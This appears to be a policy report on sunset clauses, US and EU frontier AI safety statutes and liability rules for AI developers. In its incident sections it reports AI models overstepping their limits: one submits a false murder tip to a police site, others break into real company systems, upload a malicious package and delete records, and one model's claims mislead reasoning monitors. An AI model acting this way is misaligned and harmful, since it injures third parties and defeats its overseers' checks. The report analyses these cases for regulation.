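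*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) examines temporary laws in the Israeli parliament, whose share of new laws rose from 3.5 percent in the parliament's first term to 15.4 percent in its nineteenth. Most temporary laws in the study expired, contrary to the usual belief, but the findings cast doubt on the idea that legislators use such laws to experiment and learn.

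American surveillance law is the best-known example of repeated renewal. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth 2025) argues that the need to renew Section 702, which allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications, has made Congress deliberate. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* is by a writer who had long thought expiry dates unnecessary, because Congress could amend a bad law at any time, but came to wonder whether they had some value. Sunset clauses could also help badly drafted bills become law, since earlier work cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres 2022) suggests that bills with expiry dates are more likely to pass. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) accepts that temporary laws have political drawbacks but recommends them as the norm in certain policy areas.

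Several laws that targeted harms would have gained little from an expiry date. Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote, and a vote five years later would not have brought them back. No legislature would let its ban on child abuse images lapse, so an expiry date there would not be a credible threat. Expiry dates better suit rules whose technical definitions go out of date quickly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that the European Union's definition of the riskiest AI models already looked dated.

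A mandatory evaluation avoids the risk of a lapse, but FOSTA-SESTA shows that it can achieve little. Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, who added the requirement for a GAO study, told the House that the study would "tell the story". Congress had asked GAO only about the aggravated form of the new crime and the money victims recovered, so the study did not have to measure what happened to sex workers or to lawful websites. Brookings found that most members of Congress, including the Act's main sponsors, said little about the results. One co-sponsor, Claire McCaskill, told an interviewer there was "no evidence to say that this bill didn't do its job".

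Australia's evaluation is much more informative because the regulator questioned children before the ban began and asked about harms as well as compliance. But a government does not have to reconsider a law even when its evaluation produces good results. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that government inspectors check major American regulations after they take effect, starting with a pilot study to find out whether such reviews work.

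Piloting a law in a few places first would make it possible to compare places with and without it, as the breach laws happened to do by taking effect on different dates. Website laws are harder to pilot because a company may apply one state's rule everywhere, although Pornhub was able to block individual states. Some regulators use sandboxes, which let companies try products under supervision. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) considers how regulators might learn from sandboxes, but it is conceptual and does not measure whether they prevent bad rules.

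Among these cases, consultation worked most clearly for the hacking-tool rule, which the Commerce Department withdrew after reading the comments. The department had published a complete draft and could change the text without a vote. Congress also held hearings on FOSTA-SESTA, but each side thought it had listened to the wrong people. The anti-trafficking charity Shared Hope International complained in its *Response to HR 1865 hearing* (2017) that a House subcommittee had relied on advocates for the technology industry. Representative Ro Khanna later said that sex workers had been "simply invisible".

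Days before the House vote, the R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, urged leaders not to merge the House and Senate bills without scrutiny by both chambers' judiciary committees, but the House merged them on the floor. By the time the Senate voted, 68 of its 100 members had co-sponsored the Senate's version, and supporters argued that any amendment would send the bill back to the House and might prevent it from passing. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, had told the House that he supported a narrow exception to Section 230. In 2021 he said that this was "probably one of the things I regret the most".

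## Frontier AI safety statutes

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent disasters, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report accidents. New York and Illinois have followed SB 53 closely. The American statutes therefore resemble the breach-notification laws more than FOSTA-SESTA.

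### From preventing disasters to publishing plans

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would do that many calculations in about a month. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The bill would also have barred the release of a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a working group, which recommended transparency and incident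 reporting. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the resulting bill, SB 53, a weaker sequel to SB 1047.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations and drops the cost test. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model, report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, have more to do:

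- They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they protect unreleased models from theft.
- They must follow that framework, and review it every year.
- They must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

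The legislature's June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act was tougher than the final law. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it to follow California's approach. The final version was completed in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the law neither requires outside audits nor protects whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Large developers will also have to register with the state's financial regulator and share the cost of its work.

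Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the audits that New York left out. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, and must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

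The European Union's AI Act is closer to SB 1047. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act |
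|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits January 2028 | August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Model threshold | 10^26 calculations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Duty to reduce the risk | Only what the company's own framework promises | As in California | As in California | Yes |
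| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law. California's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing an employee who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who finds a problem has to rely on general employment law. Illinois requires stronger internal reporting channels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI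 Safety Law* (2026).

### A false tip about a murder

An incident from July 2026 shows what these laws cover. Anthropic had told its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips, and submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it and two days before the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world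 impact.

SB 53 was in force, so the question is whether the tip was a "critical safety incident". The statute recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

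SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the incident to California, because nobody was hurt and the model misled the police rather than Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 may not be a "frontier model" either. Anthropic treats computing figures as commercially sensitive, but a small model could well fall below the threshold, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models.

The other laws give the same answer.

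| Law | In force on 18 July? | Did the tip qualify? | What would have started the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | Discovering the incident |
| RAISE Act | No | No, because the definition follows California's | Determining that an incident had occurred |
| SB 315 | No | No, for the same reason | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one had occurred |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No, because it caused no death, serious harm or disruption of infrastructure | Becoming aware of it, under the EU's code of practice |
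| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Probably not | Knowledge or reasonable belief |

The New York entry for the reporting deadline follows the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The voluntary European code of practice gives companies that sign it between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. SB 1047 came closest to covering the tip, because its list of incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". But the behaviour also had to make a critical harm demonstrably more likely, and a spam tip did not.

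Even if the tip had qualified for reporting, 81 days of silence could have been legal, because none of the deadlines runs from the event itself. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic found the tip more than two months after the event, which means after 18 September and at most 19 days before it told the police. If Anthropic had found it on 1 October, for example, a report would have been due by 4 October in Illinois and by 16 October in California. The Illinois deadline would have brought the report forward by twelve days, while the company had taken more than sixty to notice the tip.

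The report would also have gone to a state emergency office in California or Illinois. These statutes do not require a developer to notify the people its model has harmed, except where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury and the police are the appropriate authority to warn.

### Break-ins that nobody had to report

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026 are a stronger argument for a wider definition than a false tip that went into a spam folder. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.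 Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

On the published facts, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report any of this. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident, deceiving the developer, comes closest to applying. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through monitors that read a model's reasoning, the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitors too. A regulator might call that deception. But Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and the company makes the first judgment about whether the definition applies.

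Defenders of the narrow definition can reasonably point out that broad definitions made several older technology laws harmful. An office flooded with reports of odd chatbot behaviour might also overlook a serious one, just as Cate feared that people who received too many breach letters would ignore them. A definition could still cover a model that gains unauthorised access to someone else's system without covering every odd form submission. The European wording is broader because it includes serious harm to property, though it is uncertain whether deleted records would qualify.

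### Whether a duty to report discourages looking

The seven drafting features that critics blame for backfires mostly look harmless in these statutes. Failing to file is an offence whatever the reason, and like breach-notification laws, they punish reporting too little but not too much. But fines of $1 million are small for a company with $500 million in revenue. The statutes put no duties on users or outside researchers, so neither group can violate them.

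Under SB 1047, releasing a model that later caused a disaster could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, while withholding a harmless model would have brought no fine. Supporters would say the bill was meant to make developers hesitate. That is fair when a model is dangerous, but the penalty could also discourage the release of harmless ones.

Under the newer statutes, developers still benefit from not knowing about incidents. All three American reporting clocks depend on what the developer knows. New York's wording is the easiest to exploit, because a company can put off "determining" that an incident has occurred. Illinois prevents this by starting the clock when the facts support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, but a developer that never reads its transcripts won't have those facts. Outsiders often catch data breaches, but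 they may not catch AI incidents. The Philadelphia police, for example, did not notice the false tip in their own records.

AI companies are less tempted to avoid looking for problems than website owners were under FOSTA-SESTA, because these laws penalize companies for failing to report an incident rather than for the incident itself. A company that finds and reports one owes no fine, and the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Companies are more likely to fear damages claims, or another order like the one against Anthropic in June, than penalties under these statutes.

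Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three break-ins. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. SB 53 did not prevent that search, but the episode is not a fair test of whether the law discourages companies from looking for incidents, because nothing Anthropic found was reportable. A company that expected to find something reportable might behave differently.

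Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in in August, when staff collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noticed a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had directly identified other incidents, in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Outsiders can therefore detect AI incidents, as they can with data breaches, but only if testers have access, which a short filing deadline does not provide.

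Supporters of SB 53 can point to a partial remedy in the statute. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. A company that promises in its framework to scan its transcripts is therefore legally bound to do so, but the company decides how much to promise.

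### The price of a precise promise

A company that publishes a detailed safety plan gives the attorney general much more to enforce than one that writes in generalities. This could lead careful companies to promise less than they did when their policies were voluntary.

A dispute in the law's second month shows how much compliance can depend on wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that the company's published framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that risk level and that these were missing. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney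 general decides whether to pursue such a complaint and does not have to explain a decision not to. The easiest way for other companies to avoid a similar complaint is to rewrite ambiguous commitments so that they require less.

Still, this accusation from an outsider would have had no legal force in 2025, when a developer could ignore its own policy and risk little more than embarrassment. Under the law, a company has to defend its compliance with the policy it published. If frameworks become vaguer over the next few years, that would be evidence of a perverse effect. Anyone can check for this, because the law requires developers to publish material changes and their reasons within 30 days.

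Companies that over-comply with a disclosure law would mostly produce more paperwork. They could also say less to the public, because SB 53 now prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk but allows silence on many subjects. Its protection for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time should limit this effect.

A more practical danger is that companies will report incidents too hastily. In its first account of the break-ins, on 30 July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after further analysis convinced it that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. A 72-hour deadline makes the same mistake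 more likely. New York reduces this risk by requiring only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI.

California's SB 53 has produced little public evidence after eleven months, partly because incident reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Most of what the public learned about misbehaving models in 2026 came from company blog posts about events that the statute did not cover, so it is hard to attribute either the posts or their omissions to the law.

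### Where the thresholds fall

A threshold gives some developers a reason to stay below it. The revenue test would be hard to dodge by splitting up a company, since affiliates' revenue is counted together, and firms are unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. The computing threshold is easier to get around. It counts the original training and later fine-tuning, but not the extra computation a model uses to reason for longer before answering. A developer could also distill a larger model into a smaller one, since only the smaller model's own training seems to count. Either method may produce a capable model that no state treats as a frontier model, the gap Newsom described when he vetoed SB 1047.

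Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, carry a lighter reporting burden in practice. Anthropic could find the false tip because the model ran on Anthropic's systems and left transcripts. The developer of a downloaded model cannot see how people use it, so it learns of an incident only from the press or from someone who reports it. The same clause gives hosted services a mild reason to delete their records sooner.

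The laws can apply to foreign developers. New York's covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, and California's sets no express geographical limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Collecting a fine from a company with no American office would be harder. But unlike the sex-advertising sites that moved abroad, an American AI company has little reason to leave, because it would save only the cost of some reports and lose far more. A cluster of new models trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 calculations would be the clearest sign that the threshold is changing behaviour.

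### Testers with contracts and testers without

None of the American statutes gives independent researchers a right to examine a model or protects them from being sued for doing so. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and Goodwin (2025) notes that their transparency reports must describe any third-party involvement. A developer that barely involved third parties could comply by saying so. A researcher who works without permission still has to rely on the digital-lock exemption and the Justice Department's policy on good-faith hacking.

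Contracts give some evaluators far more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had received employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic can redact METR's reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

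Within weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much redaction matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Earlier in the year, after a pilot covering four companies, METR had reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's reason may be good, but readers cannot judge it, and METR could disclose the removals only because its agreement allowed it to.

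Evaluators' contracts are also temporary. METR's agreement to investigate the four break-ins ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as long as it needed, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. If METR's staff conclude that a redaction hides a danger, SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover them, because they are not employees of the developer. The EU's whistleblower directive, by contrast, protects people working for contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and from August 2026 it covers violations of the AI Act. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions.

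Illinois comes closest to requiring outside checks by statute, since from 2028 developers must have an auditor. They will still choose and pay that auditor, and the rule against financial interests, described in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, presumably does not cover the fee. The audit checks whether the company did what the law and its framework require, so an auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak plan. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. That is a sensible precaution, since very few organisations can do the work.

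### What the reviews will cover

Legislators have made some of these rules easy to correct. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament. New York's new office may accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, according to Davis Polk, and California has a similar provision. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027. These reviews are much more frequent than the three-year reviews for digital locks, although the legislature can ignore the advice. The statute requires the department to reconsider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident", the definition that left out the false tip and the break-ins.

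## Liability for AI developers

California can fine a developer for failing to report an accident, but the fine does not compensate the people the accident hurt. They have to sue, and American law has not settled what they must prove. President Trump's administration nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) said there are few precedents on whether the developer or its customer should pay, or on how careful a developer has to be.

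### The cases so far

Most of the lawsuits concern conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her to argue that the chatbot was a defective product (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*) and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either ruling.

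The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, are suing OpenAI in San Francisco. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* includes claims for both strict product liability and negligence, so the family can win on either theory. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That dispute would remain under either theory, because even strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, requires the family to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

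Other cases involve people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI is also asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October. So far, judges have mostly decided only whether such cases may go ahead.

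AI agents that break into computers raise a different problem, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that under this law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing", but Techdirt points out that this leaves open which person. If a company told its model to win a hacking exercise and the model broke into a stranger's database, perhaps nobody intended the break-in. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned in Bloomberg's report that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and current law might hold nobody responsible. That may be too pessimistic about civil cases. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing that state tort law, under which people sue for injuries, could adapt, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

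### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. Unlike a website that hosts a libel, a chatbot that invents one generates the text itself, so the natural reading is that Section 230 does not protect the chatbot's developer. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have both said that it does not cover generative AI.

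Developers can reasonably argue that Section 230 protects them from liability for some outputs. If a chatbot quotes a newspaper word for word, the newspaper provided the information. If a man pastes in a false accusation against his neighbour and asks for better grammar, he provided most of the libel. The protection probably weakens as the model contributes more, and no American appeals court appears to have ruled on where it ends.

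Techdirt reports that a German court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they drew connections that none of the linked sources had made. It also rejected the defence that users could check the answers for themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). German law has no Section 230, but the court's reasoning about who wrote the summary would apply equally well in the United States.

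Even companies that Section 230 covers may get less protection from it than before. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). A company can usually appeal at once if a judge refuses it immunity from suit, but if the judge rejects an ordinary defence, it usually has to go through a trial before it can appeal. For a small company, the cost of the trial may matter more than the verdict.

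### The rules on offer

Legislators could choose among six rules, which run roughly from the easiest on developers to the hardest.

Under **immunity**, a developer would not be liable even for harm it could easily have prevented. The best argument for this is that a start-up can go bankrupt defending lawsuits it would have won, and that American websites flourished after Congress protected them from such suits. The closest attempt to grant AI developers immunity was a clause in the 2025 federal budget bill that, according to PYMNTS, would have barred states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including those concerning liability. The Senate removed it 99 to 1. A newer bipartisan draft would override some state laws on AI models but keep injured people's ordinary claims, including product liability, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (*Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026).

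One option is to hold a developer liable only if it knew of a specific flaw and sold the model anyway. This is fair to honest companies, since nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose model will do. It also keeps juries from deciding with hindsight that a danger was obvious. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a slightly stricter rule, liability for reckless design, before he and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill on AI hacking in October 2026. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reports that the bill would make both developers and operators of agents liable, criminally as well as civilly. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That is closer to negligence than to recklessness, so it could make a developer liable for a danger it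 never noticed, which a recklessness standard would not.

Under a negligence standard, a developer would pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. A company can protect itself by being careful, which is what legislators want it to do. Courts can already apply negligence to AI, but there is little agreement on what counts as reasonable care in training a model. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also discussing in September whether the commerce secretary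 should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, which would test a company's care before anyone was hurt.

Under product liability, a developer would pay for harm caused by a defective model, as a carmaker does for faulty brakes. The plaintiffs in the Raine complaint argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would write this approach into federal law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists defective design, failure to warn and broken express promises among the grounds for suing. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it passed and rule out arguments based on Section 230, according to Barnes &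 Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

The case for product liability is that judges have a century of practice with it and do not need a new theory for each invention. But juries usually ask whether a safer design was available, which is hard to answer for a model whose behaviour its makers cannot fully explain. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act would help plaintiffs by letting courts infer some defects and by covering designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". The European Union has already settled that software, including AI systems, counts as a product under its revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

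A **safe harbour** would protect a developer that met a published standard from some or all claims. Companies would know in advance what to do, and legislators could ask for something useful in return. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, for example, would protect a developer when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use its product, but only if it publishes key design specifications and a model card (a document describing what the model can do and how it performed in tests). A doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses is better placed to catch its errors than the company that sold it. However, a safe harbour works only as well as its standard, and a developer that meets the standard has no legal reason to do more.

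Under **strict liability**, a developer would pay for harm its model caused, no matter how careful it had been. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and argues that training frontier models also qualifies. Opponents can reply that using AI is now very common, so Weil's argument is stronger for the few companies that train such models than for the many that use them.

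Weil's main complaint about negligence is that an injured person has to prove it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists this as one of two large gaps in current law, along with the strict limit on punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish. A victim would need to show which precaution the company should have taken, and there may be no known precaution that works. Under strict liability, the developer has to look for precautions itself, because it pays for the harm either way. What it learns no longer increases its liability, so it gains nothing by not looking.

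Several groups have proposed versions of strict liability. According to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, the Legal Priorities Project recommended it to the Senate for AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

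*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is narrower. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and only disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Universities, start-ups and companies that only use a model are exempt, but a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company.

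Congress has passed none of these bills.

### An illustrative example

In an example with invented figures, a developer will earn $5m from a model that is worth another $20m to other people. There is a 10 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would do $100m of harm, so the expected harm is $10m. A test that reliably finds the flaw costs $1m, and a fix costs $15m, so testing the model and fixing it if necessary costs $2.5m on average. Other misuse will do $6m of harm whatever the developer does. The developer signs contracts with its customers before testing, so once it has decided to sell, it must deliver a model.

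| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected profit | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known dangers | Sells without testing | $5m | $9m |
| Strict liability | Withdraws the model | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence with a duty to test | Tests, fixes any flaw and sells | $2.5m | $16.5m |

If a developer is liable only for dangers it knows about, it gains nothing from testing, which can only reveal a flaw it would then have to fix. It therefore skips the test, and society's net benefit is $9m ($25m of benefits minus $10m of expected harm from the flaw and $6m from misuse).

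Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm caused by misuse as well as harm caused by the flaw. If it tested and sold its product, it would earn $5m and pay $8.5m, so it withdraws. It would pay for all the harm but receive only a fifth of the benefits.

Under negligence, failing to spend $2.5m to prevent $10m of expected harm is plainly careless, so a developer that skipped the test would have to pay for the harm from the flaw. The developer therefore runs the test. It does not pay for the other misuse, because no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. Subtracting the $2.5m test and the $6m of harm from that misuse from the $25m benefit leaves a net value of $16.5m, but the victims of the misuse get nothing.

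Whether negligence or strict liability is better depends on the numbers. Once the developer earns more than $8.5m, it can pay for the testing, the fix and the misuse, so it would test and sell under strict liability too. If it earned $10m, the net value to society would be $21.5m under either rule, and strict liability would also compensate the victims. Strict liability can also be the better rule. If the misuse did $30m of harm instead of $6m, a developer earning $5m would still test and sell under negligence, and society would lose $7.5m overall. Strict liability would keep the model off the market.

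The assumption about contracts has a small effect on the results. A developer that could cancel its contracts after a bad test would scrap a flawed model instead of spending $15m to save $5m of earnings. The value under negligence would then be $16.1m, and under strict liability the developer would test and release once earnings passed about $7.1m.

A safe harbour could produce either of the better-known results. If the standard required the test and the fix, the value would be $16.5m, and the developer would not have to worry about a jury. If it required only a model card, the developer would publish one and skip the test, and the value would be $9m minus the cost of the paperwork.

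The $100m flaw would probably fall below the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill, unless it hurt many people or disrupted infrastructure. Under the bill, ordinary negligence and product liability law would still govern most accidents of this size.

### If courts make mistakes

The example assumes that courts judge care correctly. Suppose instead that victims of an untested model can prove negligence only some of the time. A developer that skips the test then expects to pay $10m multiplied by the victims' chance of winning, while testing and fixing cost $2.5m. If victims would win less than a quarter of the time, the developer does better by not testing, and the value falls back to $9m. This illustrates Weil's objection to negligence, which is strong where all the evidence is on the company's servers.

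Courts can also wrongly hold a careful developer liable. If they made it pay for more than about two-fifths of the misuse, it would lose its $2.5m profit and withdraw, as it does under strict liability. Strict liability avoids disputes about whether the developer took enough care, but courts must still decide what caused the harm. In the Florida State case, for example, a court would have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the chatbot and how much to the gunman.

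A duty to test also requires someone to decide which tests satisfy it. A jury can easily see that a company skipped a test all its rivals ran, but it has more trouble seeing that the whole industry's tests were poor, or that a company should have looked for a danger nobody had thought of.

### What insurance changes

A company can lose no more than it owns. If the developer in the example could pay only $20m, its expected loss from a $100m disaster would be $2m. That is less than the $2.5m cost of testing and fixing, so the developer would not test even if it were certain to lose in court.

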